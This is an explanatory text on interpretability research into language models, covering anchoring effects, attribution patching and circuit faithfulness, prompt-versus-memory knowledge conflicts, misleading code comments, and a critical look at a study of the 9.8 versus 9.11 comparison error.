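| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 / −1.41 | −0.063 / +0.023 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

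All four models moved in the expected direction on average, but by very different amounts. A change of −0.12 multiplies the odds of the anchor option over the correct one by about 1.13, while a change of −7.10 multiplies them by about 1,200.

Since m ignores seven of the nine options, Owusu and colleagues checked whether the questions with the largest drops in m also had the largest shifts in expected value towards the anchor. The last column gives the rank correlation, where 1 would mean that both measures put the questions in the same order. With high anchors, the measures agree well for the base models, but the correlation is only 0.18 for the instruction-tuned Llama. Its average drop in m is more than four times that of the base version, yet its expected value rises only about half as much. The expected value rose on just 65 of the 100 questions, although an average of 16% of the probability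 moved between options. The high number changed this model's answers without consistently raising them, so an explanation of the change in m may explain little of the anchoring.

### Estimating the effects of many patches

Activation patching needs a separate run for each part of the model, and there are far more connections between parts than parts. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. The 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B alone form more than 500,000 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

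Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from the slope of m. For each internal value, the gradient gives the rate at which m would change if that value changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all parts at once. The estimate for one part is

estimated change in m = (value in the anchored run − value in the control run) × gradient of m in the control run

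In an invented example, a head outputs only two values, 1.0 and 0.2 in the control run and 1.5 and 0.6 in the anchored run, and the gradients are −2 and 1. Multiplying each change by its gradient gives 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so patching the head's anchored output into the control run should lower m by about 0.6. The method needs one ordinary run of each prompt in a pair and one backward pass, however many parts the model has.

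Edge attribution patching scores each connection, or edge, between parts of the model instead of each part. Because the residual stream is a sum, an investigator can change what one head contributes to one recipient without changing what it contributes to the others. The formula multiplies the same difference in the head's output by the gradient of m at the recipient's input. Scores for whole parts can hide effects that cancel. If a head lowers m by 1.0 through one recipient and raises it by 0.9 through another, the head scores only −0.1 and looks unimportant, while its two connections score −1.0 and +0.9.

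Either way, the estimate assumes that m changes along a straight line as the internal value moves from one run to the other. This can be far from true. In one comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of real patches and were on average about twice as large as those effects.

The gradient estimate is especially unreliable when m is flat at the starting point. Suppose m stays at 3 while an internal value rises from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 as the value rises from 0.5 to 1. If the value is 0 in the control run and 1 in the anchored run, patching the anchored value into the control run lowers m by 2. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated change is also zero.

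Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points along the way. At 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the gradients in the example are 0, 0, 0, −4 and −4. Their average, −1.6, is much closer to the true change of −2. Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with edge attribution patching, and five points were enough in their tests. They feed the model blends of the two prompts, made by mixing the vectors that represent their tokens, and compute the gradients for each blend instead of moving each internal value separately. The prompts must have the same number of tokens, which is another reason for the string of Xs.

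### Testing a circuit with real patches

The scores only rank the parts or connections. To test the ranking, Owusu and colleagues kept the top fraction and treated it as a circuit, meaning a set of internal parts and connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. They ran the control prompt, let the circuit keep its control values, and replaced everything outside it with values from the anchored run. Faithfulness is the share of the lost logit difference that the circuit preserves:

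faithfulness = (m with only the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

The model behaves as it does on the control prompt when every connection is kept, and as it does on the anchored prompt when none are. Suppose m is 3.0 on the control prompt and 1.0 on the anchored prompt. If keeping 5% of the connections gives an m of 2.6, faithfulness is (2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. Preventing the number from affecting that 5% therefore removes 80% of its effect on m, even though it still affects all the other connections. Unlike the scores, this test uses real patches, so a poor estimate shows up as low faithfulness.

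Owusu and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and summarised the results as the area under the curve. They counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

| Method | What it scores | Area under the curve, across four models and both anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | parts | 0.361–0.671 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | parts | 0.602–0.714 |
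| Edge attribution patching | connections | 0.840–0.958 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | connections | 0.915–0.971 |
| Random choice | connections | 0.250–0.328 |

Connections between parts recovered the signal better than whole parts did in every model and for both anchors. Integrated gradients improved the scores for connections in seven of the eight comparisons. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring is better understood in terms of pathways between parts than in terms of a few biased parts.

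However, these areas make the circuits look smaller than they are. The two largest sizes were 50% and 100%, and the area between those points is 0.25 even if a circuit with half of the connections recovers nothing. The scale therefore effectively starts at 0.25, and 0.361 is a poor result. Sizes up to 5% contribute at most 0.05 to the area, so a ranking can score above 0.9 without finding a good small circuit. Even 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B is at least 25,000, which could involve a large share of the heads.

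### Where small circuits transfer

Faithfulness with 5% of the connections is a better test of whether the most important connections are the right ones. Owusu and colleagues measured it for each model's own circuit, the circuit found with the opposite anchor, and the circuit from the other version of the model. A random 5% of the connections recovered essentially nothing.

| Model and anchor tested | Own circuit | Circuit from the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version |
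|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, low | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.291 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, low | 0.890 | 1.743 | 1.863 |
| Llama base, low | 0.678 | 0.689 | 0.405 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, low | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.166 |
| Qwen base, high | 0.998 | 0.991 | 1.103 |
| Qwen instruction-tuned, high | 1.066 | 0.461 | 0.875 |
| Llama base, high | 0.856 | 0.874 | 1.000 |
| Llama instruction-tuned, high | 0.864 | 0.641 | 0.571 |

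Within a model, the effects of low and high anchors depend on mostly the same connections. The distributions of scores across layers for the two anchors correlate above 0.99, and the two anchors share 66% to 71% of their top 5% of connections, compared with 5% by chance. A circuit found with one anchor also works for the other, with areas under the curve between 0.93 and 0.98. As with the entrainment heads that work across different relations, the model doesn't seem to have a separate mechanism for each case.

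Some of this agreement arises because both comparisons replace a string of Xs with a number, so both include the model's response to seeing any number there. A control with a different number in the slot-machine sentence would remove that shared response and show more clearly which connections respond to the size of the anchor.

The base and instruction-tuned versions share 64% to 66% of their top connections, almost as many as circuits for different anchors share. Yet in the base Qwen, the low-anchor circuit from the instruction-tuned version has a faithfulness of only 0.291, compared with 0.917 for the base model's own circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama, faithfulness falls from 0.408 to 0.166 when the circuit comes from the base version. Hanna and colleagues had warned, based on other tasks, that two circuits can share most of their connections and still differ greatly in how well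 they reproduce the behaviour.

Owusu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning changes which connections matter most. The evidence comes mainly from low anchors, because with high anchors, circuits from the other version of the model do about as well as circuits from the opposite anchor. The instruction-tuned Qwen is also erratic, since both borrowed circuits greatly over-recover with low anchors, at 1.743 and 1.863. For low anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama, the high-anchor circuit does twice as well as the model's own, so the 5% of connections ranked highest there can't be the best 5%.

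### Early layers or late ones

In the Llama models, the connections with high scores start mostly in the earlier layers, and the scores drop sharply after the middle. In the Qwen models, they are spread more widely, mainly across the middle and later layers. Most of the top connections run between attention heads, but connections between heads and MLPs make up a much larger share of the top connections than of all connections. In the base Qwen model, they are about 30% of the top 5%, compared with under 5% of all connections. This suggests that anchoring involves some processing by MLPs as well as copying by heads, though it doesn't show what the MLPs compute.

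Huang and colleagues had earlier concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens in the early layers. They used activation patching on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with ten questions that had all shown anchoring in their behavioural test. They added noise to the vectors of important words in the prompt, then restored the internal values one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the values at the anchor made a difference only before the middle layers, and the effect was smaller than that of restoring the values at the words that named the subject of the question.

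For Llama, this agrees with Owusu and colleagues, but the two methods measure different things. Once attention heads have copied information from the anchor's position to later positions, restoring the values at the anchor's own position has little effect, even if the anchor still affects the answer in the last layers. We would therefore expect an early peak at that position for almost any word. Huang and colleagues also measured how closely the model returned to its answer on the anchored prompt, not how far the anchor had moved that answer. Owusu and colleagues' scores cover connections at every position and compare the anchor with a control, so they are better evidence about depth. On that evidence, anchoring is "shallow" in Llama but not in Qwen.

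### What the format leaves untested

In the multiple-choice test, the anchor is always one of the options. A model given "49" in the slot-machine sentence might favour the option "49" because the two match, without changing its estimate. If the number shifted the estimate, nearby options such as 45 should also become more likely. The measure m can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only the anchor and the correct answer. The expected value can't either, because it would rise in both cases. A slot-machine number close to some options but equal to none would test this directly.

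The strength of anchoring also depends heavily on the number of answer options. Owusu and colleagues repeated the behavioural test with two to nine options and measured how often the low anchor lowered the expected value and the high anchor raised it. For the instruction-tuned Qwen, this happened on 2% of questions with two options and 66% with nine. With two options, its answers moved away from the anchors on average, by +0.105 after low anchors and −0.421 after high ones. Nine options gave the most consistent anchoring in three of the models and nearly the most in the fourth. Using nine options is therefore sensible for studying the effect, but the results are a poor guide to how common it is.

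Anchoring is generally sensitive to such choices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested nine models in 2,430 configurations that varied the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt introduced it, the question and the treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on which defensible settings a researcher chose, they could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

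When a model writes a number freely, other mechanisms may be involved. The answer then consists of digits, so entrainment can directly favour the digits of the anchor, which it could not do when the answer was a letter. The multiple-choice options also limit the model to answers of roughly the right size, whereas in an open question it could estimate 200 days. Nobody has shown that the circuits from the multiple-choice test also produce anchoring in free answers.

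The single-letter reply also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Huang and colleagues found the lowest overall rates of anchoring in the two reasoning models they tested, but prompting an ordinary model to reason reduced anchoring less reliably. They told the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to work out its own criteria before accepting any reference value. The share of anchored questions fell from 38.3% to 19.0% when the anchor came in a question about the same quantity, but rose from 29.0% to 33.3% when it came in an unrelated statement.

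## A prompt that competes with what the model has learned

Unlike an irrelevant number, a false statement in the prompt can contradict what a model learned in training. If the model reads "The capital of France is Rome" before a question about France's capital, it has two candidate answers, Rome from the prompt and Paris from its weights. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

### The right answer depends on the request

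As with the false statement about Munich, whether the model should rely on the prompt or on what it learned in training depends on what the user wants, which can change within one conversation. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, give the example of a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion article. The model should rely on the article when the user asks for its main argument, but draw on what it learned in training when the user then asks for criticisms.

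Current models can follow such a request, though some do so much better than others. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 100 factual questions, each with a one-sentence document that contained a false answer. One instruction was to use only the document. The other was to use the model's own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

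| Model | Followed the document when told to use only the document | Followed the document when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

When not told which source to trust, the first three models followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time. Not all of these cases are real conflicts, because the models did not always know the answer. Many of the questions were obscure, and without a document GPT-5.5 answered only 62% correctly and Claude 52%. When told to use its own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick followed the document on 55.9% of the questions about obscure subjects but only 27.3% of those about famous ones.

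A longer and more convincing document is harder for a model to ignore. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and scored each response against its earlier answer. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. But the datasets listed at least two acceptable answers to each question, and the plausible passages supported a different one from the model's. A model that switched therefore failed to follow the instruction, but its new answer was not necessarily false.

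Even the wording of the question can determine whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, put a false capital in the prompt and compared several ways of asking for the real one. In Qwen3-14B, the share of answers from memory differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question-and-answer format and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". Across 31 open models, larger ones relied more on memory. But the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so we can't tell from their following the prompt there how they would choose between it and something they had learned.

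### Memory heads and context heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what happens inside the model in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on prompts like the one about Rome. Information about the question reached the last token position first. In later layers, some attention heads, which they named memory heads, brought in the answer from memory, and others, which they named context heads, copied the answer from the prompt. They located the conflict where the outputs of these heads meet. In the same month, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar picture, in which recalling a fact and copying from the prompt compete until one dominates.

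Jin and colleagues ranked the heads using path patching, a stricter form of activation patching. They ran the model once on the conflicting prompt and once with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. Then they ran the conflicting prompt again with one head's output taken from the placeholder run and every other head frozen at its original output. Freezing the other heads keeps later ones from changing their outputs to compensate.

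Jin and colleagues next switched off the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Averaged over eight models, the share of answers from memory rose from 49.7% to 93.7% when they removed context heads. When they removed memory heads, the share of answers from the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8%. They described the heads as universal because heads chosen on capitals also worked for other facts, but the effect varied. In GPT-2 XL, the share of answers from memory rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents. They also warned that these heads may have other functions, which switching them off would damage.

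The main objection is that the same head may suppress the prompt's answer in one context and support it in another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, picked the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the false claim instead, removing two of these heads lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13.

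Removing more heads could also help less, even when each removal was useful on its own. With the coherent paragraph, the intact model gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.24 with the three most useful removals, but only to 0.14 with the ten most useful. Li and colleagues suggest that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers, which both the paragraph and the other removals change. If so, "memory head" and "context head" describe how a head behaves on one kind of prompt.

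### One direction that works as a switch

Something earlier in the network might determine which answer the later heads supply. Minder and colleagues looked for it by training models to obey an instruction either to ignore the context or to consider only the context. Each prompt contained one of these instructions, a passage with a false claim, and a question about it. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 2,000 examples.

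Pair accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model gives the prompt's answer under one instruction and its own answer under the other. A model that always gives the prompt's answer would score zero. After training, the three models scored 85% to 95%.

The pairs suit patching because only the instruction differs. In Llama, copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the last position from either prompt into the other was enough to flip the answer. These layers more likely encode which source to use than retrieve the answer itself, because when patching switched the model to the prompt's answer, that answer remained unlikely until after layer 24.

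Minder and colleagues then narrowed the effect down to a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. Let h be the vector at the last position and u a vector of length 1. The intervention is

new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

The product u · h measures how far h extends along u. The formula replaces that part with a chosen value c and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. If u · h is 4 and c is −6, h moves 10 units in the direction opposite to u. To find u, the researchers copied only the part of h along u from one prompt into its partner, then adjusted u by gradient descent until the partner produced the first prompt's answer, keeping the model's weights fixed.

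In Llama, setting c = 6 makes the model answer from the prompt, and setting c = −6 makes it answer from memory. With only c set by hand and no written instruction, the trained model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% in the instruction-tuned model without the special training, well above that model's accuracy with written instructions. In the base model it gave 0% without examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it did better than in the trained model. The method also found a working direction in Gemma and in Mistral, and each also worked in the versions of the same model without the special training.

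This is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction, and the transfer suggests that the special training did not create it. It is less certain that, when researchers don't set the value along this direction, ordinary models use it to settle conflicts between the prompt and what they have learned. The main evidence is that versions of Llama in which the two instructions produced values farther apart along u also had higher pair accuracy, with a correlation of 0.908. But this compares whole models, and only on prompts with an explicit instruction, which users who paste in a document usually don't give.

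The switch also works better when the model can copy its answer from the prompt. In an arithmetic version of the task, the prompt might declare that 5 = 9 and ask for (5 + 1)/2, so the model has to calculate 5 instead of 3. The models did better when the prompt stated a false result for the whole expression.

### A wrong answer that the prompt doesn't contain

Context can compete with a learned fact without contradicting it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, put an unrelated true statement before a question and found errors with a regular form. In one of their examples, Llama-3-8B goes from prompt to wrong answer as follows:

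1. Given only "The original language of A Secret was", the model answers "French", which is correct.
2. The new prompt puts "Honda Civic, produced by Honda." before the same words.
3. The question calls for a member of a class, languages.
4. The film title points to France, and the added sentence points to Japan.
5. The model combines the class with the wrong country and answers "Japanese".

The word "Japanese" appears nowhere in the prompt, so contextual entrainment to a repeated word can't explain the answer. The model also isn't producing just any word associated with Honda, since the same kind of context leads to "Japan" when the question asks for a place. Cheng and colleagues call this class-based misgeneralisation, in which the model gives the right kind of answer but chooses the specific answer using a cue from the wrong sentence.

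The tests covered base versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia on 39 types of relation, with about 106 million combinations of question and context. Adding context lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but it changed 38.3% of the answers. Many of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or cancelled out in the accuracy figure. In about a quarter of the combinations, the model's first choice was a word that had not been among its top ten without the context. Llama-3-70B was affected about as often.

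Annotators examined 500 of these intruding answers to check whether they follow the pattern. They found a recognisable link to the context in 81.6%, the right class in 84.4% and both in 71.0%. The first figure may be too high, because people looking for a link between two words can often find one. Cheng and colleagues found stronger evidence of a link when they paired each of 100 contexts with 100 questions from the same class. Particular contexts went with particular answers far more often than expected by chance.

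The logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the residual stream at each layer, can be used to trace how the answer forms. The class of the answer appeared before the answer itself. In one Llama-3 example, the leading word was "languages" in the middle layers, then "English", and became "Japanese" only in the last layer. On average, the candidates from the context and the question separated between layers 17 and 24. The logit lens shows that a word is readable at some depth, but not that later layers use it. The claim that the model needs the class to find the answer therefore has less support than the claim that the class appears first.

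Cheng and colleagues found evidence for two competing routes by adding noise to the words of either the context or the question, then restoring one internal state at a time to see which candidate answer recovered. Information from the question's subject began to reach the last position at around layer 8, and information from the context at around layer 17. Both routes were active whichever answer the model gave, but the context's route was stronger when the model gave the context's answer.

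Cheng and colleagues then took 1,000 prompts where the model had preferred the context's answer and stopped it from attending to the context in layers 17 and 24. The average probability of the context's answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while that of the question's answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. In 465 cases, the model switched to preferring the question's answer. Blocking attention to the context in two random layers lowered the probability of the context's answer by only 4.5 points, so the chosen layers matter more than others. But over half of the errors remained, so the context also acts through other layers. The researchers call the two routes circuits, though they located them only by layer and token position and did not identify the attention heads.

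### Comments that contradict the code

In software, one part of a prompt can contradict another. A comment may say that a function checks for even numbers when the code checks for odd ones. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first program of each set, the comment and names agreed with the code. The second had a misleading comment or name, and the third had altered code under the original description. They asked four open models to predict each program's output:

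| Model | No conflict | Comment or name changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points. The models often gave the output the description implied instead of the code's actual output, and these wrong answers made up as much as 49% of all answers in some conditions. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct output for most programs with a misleading comment or name. These effects would probably be smaller for ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only programs whose conflicting description had misled at least one of the models.

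The second task was to write unit tests, short checks that compare a function's result with an expected value. The share of checks that agreed with the code fell by between 18.5 and 43.9 percentage points, and between 18% and 42% of checks followed the misleading description. Up to 15% used inputs for which the code and the description give the same result, so they would pass without revealing the conflict.

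Abdelsalam and colleagues scored both tasks by what the code does. This is clearly right for predicting output, since Python ignores comments, but less clearly so for tests. If the comment states what the programmer intended, a check based on it will fail and expose the bug, as a test should. Some of the checks scored as wrong may therefore be the useful ones.

For the internal analysis, the researchers copied the residual stream at one token position and layer between matched programs with and without the conflict, then measured how far this shifted the model's preference toward the other answer. In one Qwen example, the code returns True but the changed word "odd" implies False. The effect appeared first at "odd" in an early layer, then at the "0" in the code's parity check, and finally at the last position. The order was the same across models. The effect typically peaked at about layer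 2 for the changed words, layers 10 to 11 for a few tokens in between, and layers 23 to 26 for the last position. When the models wrote tests, the information also passed through tokens they had already generated.

The first and last of these stages, where recovery was about 1, are close to inevitable. Almost any changed word would show the early peak, as with the anchors, and the last position directly determines the output. The middle stage is more informative because so few tokens carry the conflict there, with a median of one per run. Their typical recovery of 0.52 is partly due to selection, since Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens with recovery above 0.3 and took each one's best layer. The patches don't show which heads move the information or how the model weighs the comment against the code.

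### One competition or several?

All three studies describe competing answers that meet late in the network, but the answers come from different sources. In Minder and colleagues' task, the prompt states one answer and the weights supply the other. In the Honda example, the prompt states neither answer. It contains two competing cues, and the model needs learned knowledge to get from Honda to Japan and from the film to France. In the Python programs, both sources are in the prompt. Training still matters, since a model has seen many functions whose names describe them accurately, but no single stored fact contradicts the prompt.

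The layers involved look more alike than the tasks do. In the Llama models, layer 24 of 32 is important both for the switch experiments and for the effect of irrelevant context, and the code conflict reaches the last position at a similar depth. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because a model may determine most short answers at that depth. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two candidate answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network in every model family they tested.

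A direct test would be to set Minder and colleagues' direction to "memory" while the model reads the Honda prompt. If the direction controls the influence of context in general, the model should answer "French" again. If it controls only whether the model accepts a claim about the subject of the question, the model should still answer "Japanese", because the sentence about Honda makes no claim about the film. It is unclear what the setting should do on the Python programs, since "use the context" would favour the comment and the code equally. None of the three studies ran this test, so for now it is safer to assume that these are several competitions with a similar final stage, and that a direction that controls one may have no effect on the others.

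## "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" in three prompt formats

The layout of a prompt can change a model's answer even when the layout adds no claim and no other number. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied one such case in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that Meta released in 2024. The model answered "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in two others. Sandoval traced the error to the attention heads of a single layer and reported repairing it perfectly. The paper's claims are unusually strong, and several contradict each other.

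The error comes from an earlier generation of models. In July 2024, a version of the question using 9.9 and 9.11 went viral, and The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024) reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral model all chose 9.11. In Opper's more recent one-question poll, *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, the four models polled (GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) all answered correctly. Liang's *9.9 vs 9.11* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. When asked which version is bigger, it chose 9.9, although software version 9.11 comes after 9.9.

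### The same question in three layouts

Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times:

| Format | Text around the question | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Q:" before it, "A:" on the next line | 100% |
| Chat template | markers that open and close the user's turn and open the model's | 95% |
| Plain | "Answer:" after it | 0% |

These figures are uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Sandoval reports a 100% error rate for the chat template, and an appendix lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the format that reliably gives the right answer.

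In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) attributes the error to tokenisation. The model receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", so it may compare 11 with 8 as whole numbers. Small models sometimes write this mistake out, as when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8 (*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, 2025). Tokenisation can explain why a model might answer 9.11, but not why the prompt format affects the answer, because the question has the same tokens in all three formats.

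The layout might instead affect how the model interprets 9.11. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) suggests that context may determine whether a model treats digits as a quantity or a string of characters. The model could also interpret 9.11 as a chapter number, date or software version.

Format effects also appear in tests with many more questions. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared arithmetic written in numerals with the same arithmetic written in words. Across 13 models, median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. Models that were more accurate in English also tended to use more of the same internal units for English and numerals (correlation 0.75). This is only a correlation across 13 models, but it suggests that a model may fail on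 a format that doesn't activate the units it uses for numerals.

### Reading the prediction at each layer

Sandoval first used the logit lens to find where the plain and question-and-answer formats diverge. As in the Honda example, the lens shows roughly what the model would predict if it skipped all the layers after a given one. It can miss information that an early layer stores in a form the final conversion into logits can't decode.

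At layer 25 of 32, "9" became the most likely next token in the plain format, with a probability of 22.2% according to the paper's text and 58.5% according to a figure. In the question-and-answer format, "9" had a probability of 0.3% and "both" had 36.5%. Sandoval concludes that in the plain format, the model commits to the correct answer at this layer.

But "9" is the first token of both 9.8 and 9.11. Its rise shows that the model is about to answer with a number, not which number. A better test would add "9." to the end of the prompt, as the start of the model's answer, and compare the next tokens:

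M = logit of "8" − logit of "11"

A positive M favours the correct answer. The layer where M differs between the formats would show where the choice between the two numbers becomes readable.

Layer 25 may also have no special connection to this error. *All for One* (2025) found that correct answers to ordinary arithmetic problems become readable around layer 24 in Llama-3-8B, with similar results in Llama-3.1-8B.

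### From gibberish to a repair

Sandoval then turned to activation patching, copying internal values from the plain run into the question-and-answer run:

1. Copying the whole state of a layer, or of several layers together, produced gibberish such as "://://".
2. Copying only the attention output of one layer worked at layer 10. The model gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs. Layers 6 to 9 gave wrong or ambiguous answers, and layers 11 to 28 gave wrong ones.
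3. Copying only layer 10's MLP output did not repair the error.
4. Copying layer 10's attention in the opposite direction, from the question-and-answer run into the plain run, produced the error in all 1,000 runs.

If the patches worked as described, the third and fourth results would be good evidence that layer 10's attention carries the difference between the formats for this pair of numbers. Sandoval had also tested the simpler explanation that format tokens such as "Q" and "A" contribute too much of layer 10's attention output in the failing format. Their share was 75.6% in that format and 59.4% in the working one, but setting it to values between 40% and 60% didn't correct the answer.

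The gibberish is a reason to doubt the patching, though Sandoval takes it as a sign that the two formats store information in incompatible ways. If a patch replaces the residual stream at every position, all later layers receive exactly what they received in the plain run, so the first token of the answer must be the same as in that run, even if the formats store information differently.

A more likely cause is that the prompts were misaligned. Sandoval copied values position by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. The other prompt starts with "Q:", which takes up two tokens, so the value saved at "bigger" in the plain prompt would replace the value at "Which". The last positions of the longer prompt, where the model starts its answer, would keep their original values. When Variengien and Winsor copied the whole residual stream only at the last position, the models still gave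 sensible answers.

The successful patch at layer 10 used the same alignment, so it is unclear what information the patch moved. Sandoval also describes the patch sometimes as copying the heads' attention patterns and sometimes as copying what the heads add to the residual stream. These two interventions could have different effects.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

The 1,000 runs add almost no evidence. At temperature 0, a model always chooses the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sandoval nevertheless treats the runs as independent trials and gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the success rate of the repair. When every trial succeeds, a simple lower limit is the success rate p that satisfies

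pⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of independent trials. For n = 1,000 this gives 99.7%, but for n = 1 it gives only 5%. Repetition can show that the software is stable, but not that the repair works on other questions.

The 95% error rate for the chat template is also puzzling, since a prompt run deterministically should fail either every time or never. Small numerical differences between runs could occasionally change a close decision, but Sandoval does not mention this. In a comparison of several models, Sandoval reports error rates such as 85% and 25% from ten runs each, but ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

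Different numbers provide more independent evidence, and Sandoval tried five pairs:

| Pair | Plain format | Question-and-answer format | Success of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | correct | wrong | 100% |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | 0% |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | correct | correct | not applicable |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | correct | correct | not applicable |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | correct | correct | not applicable |

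The error appears in two of the five pairs, and the repair works for one of those two. Sandoval instead writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, and that this covers 80% of the pairs. The model compares 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in the format that supposedly causes the failure, even though this pair has the same structure as 9.8 and 9.11.

The order of the numbers also needs a control. In both failing pairs, the larger number comes first, so a tendency to choose the second number would look like a comparison error. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports this tendency in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B when one number was in scientific notation. Such a tendency can't be the whole explanation here, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly chose 8.7 over 8.12, but it could contribute when the choice is close.

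Yuchi and colleagues also show that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the information to answer correctly. On questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 55.1% correctly in a question-and-answer layout, but a linear classifier trained on its internal states identified the larger number 94.8% of the time. The classifier may rely on information that the model doesn't use, so this result doesn't show where the answer goes wrong.

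A convincing test of the format effect would use hundreds of number pairs in both orders, with several wordings of each format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a similar check on a different task. In one comparison, the circuits overlapped by 74.9% when the instruction was reworded, and by 65% to 70% when the wording stayed the same but the data were split in half. Without a baseline like the split-data comparison, an investigator can't tell a difference due to format from ordinary variation between samples.

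### All 32 heads, or any eight with even numbers?

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval first states that the repair needs all 32 and that no subset works even partially. Sandoval later reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads are enough, that seven always fail, and that odd-numbered heads never help. The results for single heads also conflict. A figure shows that each even-numbered head repairs the error alone, but a table gives a single head a success rate of 0%.

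Whether an attention head has an even or odd number shouldn't matter. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so reordering the heads together with their weights doesn't change it, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows algebraically. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that several heads in Llama-3.1-8B share some of their weights, and according to *LEMON* (2026), such heads can be swapped only within their group. But each group in this model contains four neighbouring heads, two even and two odd, so an even-numbered head could still be swapped with an odd-numbered one.

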